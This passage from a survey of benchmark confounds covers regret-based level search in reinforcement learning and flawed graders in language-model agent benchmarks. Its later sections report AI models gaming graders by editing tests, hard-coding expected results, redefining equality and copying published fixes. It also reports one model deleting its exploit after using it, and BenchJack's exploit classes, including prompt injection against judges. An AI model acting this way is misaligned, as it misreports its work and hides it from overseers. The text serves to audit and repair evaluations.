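When the coin is on the left of the corridor, the runner's true regret is 1, and the results of the formulas depend largely on what its critic predicts. A prediction of 1 is realistic, because the critic of the CoinRun agent studied by Langosco and colleagues gave high values near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. With more experience of levels with the coin on the left, the runner's critic might learn to predict 0.

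The table gives each estimate after an ordinary run to the right, without discounting. "Found" means that an earlier run on this level reached the coin by luck or, for PAIRED, that one of the second agent's runs reached it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the estimates in the last two rows.

| Estimate | Predicts 1, coin never found | Predicts 1, coin found | Predicts 0, coin found |
|---|---|---|---|
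| PAIRED | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of prediction errors (2020 level replay) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive value loss (2021 level replay, ACCEL) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo (2021 level replay) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best return so far minus current average return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Computed optimum minus current average return | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Positive value loss misses the confound in all three cases because the runner never does better than its critic predicts. The original 2020 score, which was not meant to measure regret, detects the confound while the critic is wrong. Only comparison with the computed optimum detects it in all three cases.

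Experiments also give reason to distrust the estimates. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, trained an agent to steer a simulated robot using distance sensors, then compared the estimates with the agent's success rate on 2,500 levels. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, the opposite of what a measure of regret should do. Positive value loss gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect that the critic predicts poorly when the agent can see only part of its surroundings. Selecting levels by regret worked well where they could compute regret exactly.

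Their alternative is to train on levels with high learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Agents trained this way did better than those trained with level replay or ACCEL in four environments. However, learnability is unsuitable for finding confounds. The runner always fails when the coin is on the left, so those levels have zero learnability, as do the levels it always solves.

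### Minimax regret and the wrong goal

A policy that minimizes its worst-case regret must account for rare levels. Besides their result about average returns, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its expected return is within ε of the best possible on every mix of the available levels.

Regret on any mix of levels cannot exceed the worst-case regret. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mix. The runner's worst-case regret is 1, so the minimax criterion rules it out even if left-hand coins are rare in training.

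The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything it needs. Suppose it has to guess which of two identical doors hides a coin. A policy that chooses at random has a regret of 0.5 whichever door is correct, and no policy has a lower worst case. That policy could also have a regret of up to 0.5 on other levels without making its worst case worse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared level replay and ACCEL with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, then tested all the agents on levels meant to separate the two goals.

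| Environment | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the ordinary agents still did well on normal levels but went for the corner, the dish or the keys when these no longer led to the reward. In Cheese in the Corner, even with only 1% of levels separating the goals, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese. The strongest combination, ACCEL with a computed optimum, worked in all three environments at every share above zero, the smallest being one level in 100,000.

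The regret-based methods succeeded by finding separating levels and replaying them much more often than the generator produced them. On Cheese on a Dish, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the wrong goal than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

The thresholds depend on the set-up. The agent's observation in Cheese on a Dish marked the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers marked the dish in one layer too, even ordinary training was fairly robust with a small share of separating levels. The thresholds of 1% and 10% therefore can't be used to estimate how many separating levels another benchmark needs.

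Regret-based training without a computed optimum also failed when separating levels became rare enough. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the best return so far. An agent on a level with ten keys and three chests rarely gets a high return by chance, so the best return so far was too low and the estimate understated the regret. Computing the true optimum avoided this, but it required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests on each level, and few benchmarks are simple enough for that.

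When the generator always put the cheese in the corner, and so produced no separating levels, the standard version of ACCEL failed because its edits could move walls and the starting position but not the cheese. When edits could also move the cheese, ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal, even with the same generator.

### Searching for failures in finished agents

Adversarial search can be used to test an agent without training it further. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2018), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues applied this approach to agents that navigate mazes. They asked whether the usual distribution of settings has biases that produce agents that fail in particular cases despite a high average score. This is close to asking whether a benchmark has a confound, though an agent can also fail on a maze for other reasons.

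Random sampling is enough for a simple worst-case test. Rutherford and colleagues draw 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each and select the levels where it did worst. They then run the agent again on those levels and report only the new success rate.

The second round corrects for bad luck in the selection of the worst levels. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every level would appear to succeed only about 58% of the time on its worst 100, but retesting those levels would give about 90%. If 2% of corridors had the coin on the left, the runner would average 98% over all 10,000. Its worst 100 would all have the coin on the left, and it would score 0 on them in both rounds. If only one corridor in 1,000 had the coin on the left, about ten of the worst 100 would be such corridors, and the reported figure would be around 90%.

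More complex games need a directed search. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) tested TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. The paper's method, MADRID, divides the possible situations into cells and keeps the worst failures it finds across them. It repeatedly selects a stored situation, alters it and evaluates the result, using regret to decide what to keep (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025).

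The division into cells makes the search return varied failures instead of many copies of one. This helps testers find confounds, because they need to see what the failures have in common. The search exposed serious errors in TiZero's tactical decisions, which are mainly evidence about TiZero. They would count against the football benchmark only if a team could win its usual matches without the tactical skill that researchers take a high score to show.

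### Opponents that beat strong Go programs

The board and rules of Go are the same in every game, but the opponent can vary, so researchers can search for opponents instead of levels. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human.

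These opponents do not play Go well, but they win by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Unlike a loss to a stronger player, a loss to them indicates high regret, because sounder play would have avoided it. Human experts could learn the method and beat the strongest programs without a computer's help. The opponents also beat other Go programs they had never trained against, so the weakness is probably not specific to one network.

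The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that its developers had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, one of which replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. New attacks of the same general kind, called cyclic attacks, still worked against all three, so the type of network is not the whole cause of the weakness.

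KataGo beats strong players in ordinary games, and a rating is meant to predict such results, so it would go too far to say that its high rating rests on a confound. But the rating is not evidence that KataGo judges every kind of position soundly, since its usual opponents seldom create the positions where it fails.

### Searching the corridor twice

Whether a search can find the runner's shortcut depends on how the designers wrote the generator. Suppose first that the generator accepts three parameters: the corridor's length, its colours and the end where the coin lies. By default it puts the coin on the right. An ACCEL-style search starts from a default corridor and changes one randomly chosen parameter at a time.

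Each edit has a one-in-three chance of moving the coin, so the chance that ten edits all leave it in place is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. When the coin moves to the left, the best possible score is still 1, the runner scores 0, and the search records a regret of 1. The search goes on to collect corridors of many lengths and colours, all with the coin on the left. The tester can see from this common feature what the runner is doing wrong, even if nobody had suspected the coin's position.

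Now suppose the program always puts the coin at the right end and varies only the corridor's length and colour. The runner scores 1 in every corridor the search can build, so its maximum regret is 0. A longer search or a better estimate of regret would not change this. The runner satisfies the minimax criterion and the theorem's guarantee holds, but only for corridors with the coin on the right.

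Jiang and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that training will not produce robust agents if the free parameters fail to cover the situations that matter, and that these parameters can be hard to choose.

To let others search a benchmark, its designers therefore have to turn its fixed rules into parameters. The most important are the positions of the goal and the agent, the behaviour of any opponent (such as the one in Pong), and the pairing of instructions with scenes.

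Testers should also be able to set each parameter directly. If a generator accepts only a seed, a search can find only the levels that random sampling happens to produce. Designers should supply a solver or a strong reference agent where they can, since the search needs an estimate of the best possible score.

A search that finds high regret gives testers a concrete level to examine. If it finds none, the result applies only to the parameters the search could change, so a report of low regret should list those parameters.

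## Language-model agent benchmarks: flawed graders and automated audits

An agent in CoinRun can only run and jump, so any shortcut it finds has to be in the levels. A language-model agent can run commands, edit files and often search the web, so it can reach things the benchmark's designers never considered part of the task, sometimes including the program that grades its work. In these benchmarks, the confound is often in the grader or in files left near the task.

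### How a task is built and graded

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, compare a task to a timed exam. It has five parts:

- The instruction tells the agent in ordinary language what to do.
- The sandbox is an isolated computer with the necessary software and files.
- The grader is the code that runs after the agent stops and decides whether it succeeded.
- The reference solution is a known correct answer, which shows that the task is solvable.
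- The resource limits set how much time, memory and processing power the agent gets.

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. As Epoch AI explains, the agent receives the code from before the fix and the original description of the problem, and must write a fix of its own. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent does not see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

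Other graders compare the final state of a database with the expected one, search the agent's answer for a certain phrase, or use another language model to judge the result. A program can easily detect that an agent has touched a coin, but there is no such simple test for whether a bug is fixed, so all of these graders check something that usually accompanies success. If an agent can satisfy the check without doing the task, the benchmark has a confound. If a developer also uses the grader's verdict as a reward in training, the same flaw makes the reward wrong.

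### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader marks the task as solved if and only if the agent solved it. They turned these requirements into a checklist, added items on reporting results, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

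| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input's values but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores extra text and relies on an unchecked language-model judge | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
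| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

In τ-bench, an agent deals with customers and has to follow a company's rules. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, but the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. That agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. In the retail part of the benchmark, only 6% of tasks had this flaw.

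The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful despite its lower score. It may have solved many of the possible tasks, where the do-nothing agent gets no credit, and failed the impossible ones by making forbidden changes. The overall score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of task. Designers could keep the impossible tasks, since recognizing them is a useful skill, but they should require an explicit refusal and report the results for those tasks separately. Running a do-nothing agent before release would have exposed the problem with almost no effort.

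WebArena tests whether agents can use websites. The blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) describes a task in which an agent had to calculate how long a route takes. WebArena marked the agent's answer, "45 + 8 minutes", as correct, although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications, while it was still in development. Its grader detected one kind of attack by looking for a certain command in the database log, but didn't check that the database had executed it. That error alone inflated performance by 32.5%. Agents also kept passing one type of attack in trial runs. This seemed too easy, and Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could reach the target server directly, without going through the application they were supposed to attack.

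### Copied fixes and overly strict tests in SWE-bench

Every SWE-bench task has a published answer, because somebody fixed the bug years ago. In some cases the answer was also inside the sandbox, because the copy of the code given to agents could include the project's history of changes made after the bug report. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed SWE-bench score of 81.4%, obtained roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading this history and copying the fix.

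Some tests were also too weak to catch incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues, who found that agents passed with incorrect fixes on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to ddkang, stronger tests changed the leaderboard positions of 24% of agents.

OpenAI's own audit found mostly the opposite error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

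- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the original fix that a correct solution does not need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instruction.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instruction did not mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

(Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI reported tests that reject correct ones.)

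An overly strict test lowers scores by itself, but it becomes a confound when an agent has memorized the original fix. The agent can then pass by supplying an expected function name that it could not work out through programming skill. OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instruction did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

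To find out how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some original fixes or details of the instructions word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

The flawed tasks, about 82 or 16% of the benchmark, also limited honest scores. An agent that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

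OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Software agents then reviewed the flagged tasks more closely, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. If that estimate is right, at least 10 points of the best models' 80.3% pass rate must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes could be due to tests that accept incomplete fixes, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review.

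### BenchJack: searching for an exploit

People found the flaws above by reading code or noticing suspicious results. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues released BenchJack, which automates the search. It has a coding agent try to score as high as possible without doing any of the tasks, so it looks for shortcuts directly, whereas adversarial level generation looks for levels that expose them. BenchJack works in three stages.

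1. In reconnaissance, the agent installs the benchmark and locates its scoring code and task files. It maps every point where the grader handles something that the tested agent can influence.
2. In the flaw scan, it compares the benchmark with a list of eight known classes of flaw and records the location and severity of each match. Conventional code-analysis tools help to find the simpler patterns.
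3. In exploit construction, it writes a program that exploits the flaws, runs it and improves it. The program has to go through the benchmark's official procedure, and may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

The last stage guards against false alarms, because a score is easier to check than an opinion about someone else's code. Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks. The table lists the eight classes and the benchmarks in which each was a main cause of the successful exploit.

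| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Main flaw in |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent controls | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Prompt injection | Text in the answer manipulates a language-model judge | None |
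| Weak string matching | Certain words are enough to pass | WebArena |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | MLE-Bench |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it does not need | None |

BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, it scored below 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader resets the known test files but leaves other files that the agent has created. It then runs the tests with those files present and accepts the reported results without checking them, so one small file can make all the tests appear to pass.

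The audit listed 219 flaws, but this count is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task. A hundred single-task flaws might barely change the average score, while one flaw that affects every task can make all the scores meaningless.

#### The repair loop

Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, and then BenchJack attacked it again. The first round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack could look for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

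SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit after the first round. The researchers attribute such failures to running the agent and the grader in the same environment, where a patch can block one route to the grader but cannot remove the agent's access. To remove it, the designers would have to move the grader somewhere the agent cannot reach.

A result of zero means that BenchJack found no exploit, but a stronger attacker might find one. The result also does not show that the repaired grader still accepts correct solutions. A grader can block every exploit by rejecting every submission, so designers should also run several different correct solutions through it after each repair.

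### Comparing the parts of a task for under $15

Many of the flaws in SWE-bench were contradictions between the instruction and the tests. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool released in April 2026 that looks for such contradictions without needing an agent to attempt the task. BenchGuard gives a language model the instruction, reference solution, grader and sandbox description, and asks it to find inconsistencies among them.

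One automated audit covered 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Independent experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, correcting 24 problems. Five language models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The whole audit cost $14.38, about 29 cents per task, and took less than 12 minutes.

The price does not include checking the results. The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues spent just under an hour sorting through those that matched none of the experts' corrections, and were left with five strong candidates for further defects. In one case, all five models flagged that the reference solution removed two samples from the data, although the instruction did not call for this. The experts had not mentioned it.

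On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the instruction required chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grader checked for drug names. Several rounds of expert review had missed both defects.

These examples would mostly cause good agents to fail, so they are not confounds. The method is also less suited than BenchJack to finding confounds, because a task's parts can be consistent while the agent still has access to the answer.

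### TestJack: auditing the successful runs

Another way to audit a benchmark is to examine the solutions it has accepted. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports such an audit, in which a program examines each successful run.

1. It prepares three copies of the project: one with the agent's changes, one with the reference solution and one with neither.
2. It divides the instruction into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
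3. It looks through the agent's code for likely faults, such as fixed answers for the tested inputs or sections that no test ever runs.
4. For each suspected fault it writes a new test, which must fail on the agent's code and pass on the reference solution.
5. A second language model checks that the new test demands only what the instruction requires. If at least one failed test survives this check, the program overturns the success.

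In the last two steps, running the reference solution confirms that the new test can be passed, and checking the test against the instruction helps avoid failing an agent that solved the problem another way. The second check is needed because the reference solution contains many choices that the instruction doesn't require, and the test could wrongly depend on them.

| Benchmark | Successful runs | Overturned | Success rate before and after |
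|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the overturned runs. Its designers wrote new tests to avoid the weak tests that come with public projects. The low figure for SWE-bench Verified is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the benchmark's tests tend to be too strict.

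The corrected success rates are probably too low, because Yao and colleagues examined only runs that had passed. They could remove undeserved passes but not restore those that strict tests had wrongly denied. In many of the overturned runs, the agent had overlooked a requirement, as a programmer might, rather than cheated. The passing grade then overstates how complete the work is, but the agent may still have most of the ability being tested.

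Auditing every run is much more expensive than reading the tasks, so Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version on three of the benchmarks. It audits a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to the rest. Checking 2,931 successful runs this way cost $4,037, or about $1.40 per run. Yao and colleagues put the saving at 84.6%, which implies about $9 per run for the full audit. The cheaper version found 72.4% of the runs that the full audit had overturned, so it is useful for finding suspicious tasks. But the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of its verdicts, which makes it too unreliable for correcting scores.

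These experiments also suggest that designers can discover little about a grader's flaws before any agent has attempted the task. When the program wrote extra tests from the task materials alone, it caught only 13.4% of the runs that the full audit overturned. SWE-ABS, an earlier method that also writes its tests in advance, caught 9.9%. Designers would probably find more by having several strong agents attempt the tasks before release and auditing the runs that pass.

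### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, was prepared more carefully than most benchmarks. Before release, its designers tested for exploits and had both people and language models review the tasks. Users still filed more than 50 reports of defects within months.

Buchanan and colleagues combined these reports with records of earlier runs and an audit by language-model agents. In November 2026, they described the resulting repairs to 28 tasks, which were released as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

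| Defect | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the grader disagree | 16 | The grader required an unchanged database file, but the instruction did not mention this |
| The task changed after release | 12 | A software package or website that the task depends on changed |
| The sandbox or its limits were inadequate | 8 | The reference solution barely fitted into the available memory |

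The auditing agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were repaired, for a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures overstate their accuracy because the agents had helped to decide which tasks needed repair. In an independent check of 34 tasks from another benchmark, Harbor-Index, human reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks the agents flagged, a precision of 86%. The reviewers also found defects that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

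Rerunning the reference solutions is one part of the audit that needs no judgement. If a solution no longer passes, something has changed since release. Cheaper language models often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, but rerunning the solutions detects it automatically.

#### Effects on scores and ranks

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places. The order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean no change. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, rose three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs helped only agents good enough to solve them.

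Five tasks accounted for most of the change. In one of them, the agent writes a single file that works as both a C and a Python program. The average success rate on that task rose from 5% to 80%. The old grader had been rejecting valid solutions, so most of the repairs corrected scores that were too low.

At least one repair lowered scores instead. On a typesetting task called "overfull-hbox", a sandbox fault had left the grader without the information it needed to detect wrong answers. After the repair, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

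The time limit also affected comparisons. More than half of the failed runs ended because time ran out. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard software. Most of this gap disappeared when both had 32 times as long, so it was mainly a difference in speed. The gap is misleading only if readers take the score as a measure of what the model can do given enough time.

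The three kinds of defect differ from the flaw that BenchJack exploited in Terminal-Bench, where the agent and the grader shared an environment. A benchmark with sound instructions and working software can still be open to such an exploit, so designers need both kinds of audit.

### How often models exploit the flaws

An exploit, like a successful probe, shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any published score came from it. A developer could reasonably respond to BenchJack's findings by saying that its own model never exploited the grader. Whether that defence holds depends on what models do in ordinary runs.

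#### Impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily models cheat when they cannot solve a task honestly. Its tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming exercises, with the tests altered to contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects the wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results for the same input. The agents can see and edit the tests, but are told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone.

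Any pass therefore reveals a shortcut, which makes every task a separating level.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected result, counted how many times the test had called it, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

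The rates depended strongly on the set-up. The table shows how often two models passed conflicting tasks before and after a change.

| Change | Tasks from | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to stop and report faulty tests, instead of a looser instruction | LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% | Over 85% → 33% |
| Given a way to end the run and ask for human help | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

The option to ask for help had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero for the models tested, but it also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks.

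These rates cannot be applied directly to ordinary benchmarks, where an honest solution usually exists and a model has less reason to look for an exploit. The loosest instruction also told the models to pass all the tests, so some may have interpreted exploits as what the user wanted. Still, the experiment shows that many models could and did get around a grader when honest work failed. Exploits would also raise scores the most in those cases.

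#### Ordinary benchmark runs

Models have also exploited benchmark flaws in normal runs. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an evaluation organization, that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited their graders in more than 30% of runs. Cursor, a programming software company, examined runs of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The model found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of those runs, and it took the fix from the project's history in 9%.

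According to a summary by gmagazine, 63% of the model's successes on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieving the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and the history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Tasks solved with retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but the score dropped by only 14 points when retrieval was no longer possible. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, so counting the runs with an exploit would greatly overstate how much the exploit raised the score.

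The estimate of 14 points could be wrong in either direction. Blocking the internet also removes legitimate help, such as manuals, but a model without internet access may still reproduce a fix from its training.

The flaw's effect on rankings may matter more than its average effect on scores. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro under the same restrictions, so the flaw did not raise all scores equally. The summary also reports that newer models used such shortcuts more than older ones. Zhong and colleagues found a different pattern among Claude models, where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. They told their agents not to tamper with the tests, whereas looking up a published fix may not have seemed forbidden.

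The objection is therefore right about BenchJack's near-perfect scores, which show what is possible but are not evidence about how any particular model behaves. It is much weaker for flaws that models come across during normal work, such as answers available on the web. It fails for τ-bench, where an agent can get credit for an impossible task just by giving up.

Developers could try to settle the question by searching the records of their runs for exploits, but this is unreliable. Language models that monitored the ImpossibleBench runs caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Wang and colleagues also mention that Anthropic's Mythos Preview once deleted its exploit after using it. Repeating the evaluation with the loophole closed, as Cursor did, avoids this problem because it measures the change in the score directly.

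## Why the confounds were found late

The table gives dates for six of the confounds described so far. The detection lag is the time between a benchmark's release and the first published test showing that the confound affects its scores. Earlier remarks or tests may exist, so the lags are upper limits.

| Benchmark and confound | Release | First published remark on the regularity | First test of its effect | Repair | Detection lag |
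|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari: the games are deterministic | June 2013 | January 2015 at the latest | January 2015 | September 2017 (sticky actions) | 1 year 7 months |
| Atari Pong: the opponent's paddle follows the ball | June 2013 | 2024 at the latest | 2024 | 2024 (altered opponents) | About 11 years |
| CoinRun: the coin is always at the far right | December 2018 | December 2018 | May 2021 | May 2021 (random coin positions) | 2 years 5 months |
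| SMAC: armies and starting positions never change | 2019 | 2019 | December 2022 | December 2022 (SMACv2) | 3 to 4 years |
| LIBERO: the scene gives away the task | 2023 | October 2025 at the latest | October 2025 | October 2025 (LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus) | 2 to 3 years |
| SWE-bench Verified: some tests accept incorrect fixes | 2024 | 2025 at the latest | 2025 | None (OpenAI stopped reporting scores in 2026) | Under 2 years |

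CoinRun's lag depends on which release it is counted from. The 2021 test used the Procgen version, which appeared in December 2019, making the lag only 1 year 5 months from that release.

### Three meanings of "unnoticed"

Researchers can miss a regularity, see it without realizing that it affects scores, or know that it affects scores and still leave the benchmark unchanged. The table contains examples of all three.

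The rule that moves the Pong opponent is the clearest example of a regularity that researchers missed. Delfosse's team learned of it only when their agent's decision tree led them to investigate.

Cobbe and colleagues printed the positions of the character and the coin in the paper that introduced CoinRun, but nobody published a test of whether those positions mattered until 2021. SMAC's maps also openly fixed each army and its starting position. Ellis and colleagues cite two earlier groups that had randomized the number or the types of units, but those groups wanted to know how well agents cope with new battles. Neither analysed whether the original battles required agents to use their observations.

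Researchers knew about Atari's determinism early on, and most of the delay came between testing a fix and proposing it as the standard. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, tried three ways of adding randomness: a random number of idle steps at the start (up to 499), occasional random actions, and occasional repeats of the previous action. They wanted a method that would hurt the performance of an agent that had memorized its actions, but not of one that had trained with some randomness. Repeating actions did this best. Machado and colleagues proposed the same rule, called sticky actions, as the standard 2 years and 8 months later.

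Some precautions are even older. The environment had an optional random start in 2015, and Cobbe's team traces using random actions to guard against overfitting back to 2012.

People who had played the games by hand had some reason not to expect the games to be deterministic. According to Hausknecht and Stone, programmers commonly used a random number generator that always started from the same value but advanced on every frame, including during the title screen. A person takes a slightly different time to press start each time, so the "random" events differ, while a program that always starts on the same frame gets the same events.

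Five premises together go some way towards explaining the delays, although none of them fits every case.

### Held-out levels came from the same generator

Testing on held-out levels cannot expose a cue that the generator always pairs with the goal, but such a test can look convincing, as it did with CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues found that dropout, weight penalties, altered images, batch normalization and random actions each improved performance on unseen levels. A policy that runs right and avoids obstacles could benefit from all of them.

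*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) similarly reports that agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels completed 62 to 64% of unseen levels, while agents trained on 100,000 completed over 99%. This was good evidence that the agents could handle new levels, but it probably also made the question of what they were pursuing seem settled.

This premise does not fit Atari or SMAC as stated, because agents there trained and tested on the same levels, so there was no held-out set to falsely reassure researchers. It does fit if broadened to say that none of the standard tests included a level on which the shortcut failed. But this explains only why the routine test missed the confound. Researchers could have built other levels, and Cobbe's team had already written a second game that scattered coins across platforms.

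### Rising scores look the same either way

By the time Ellis and colleagues tested SMAC, over 600 works had cited it, and after years of improvement the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most maps. Some methods did well even though each agent learned independently, without the information about the whole battle that other methods use in training. This was a warning sign, because SMAC was meant to test cooperation between agents that each see only part of the field. The success of these methods could mean that the algorithms were very good or that the battles required little cooperation, and a high win rate is consistent with either explanation.

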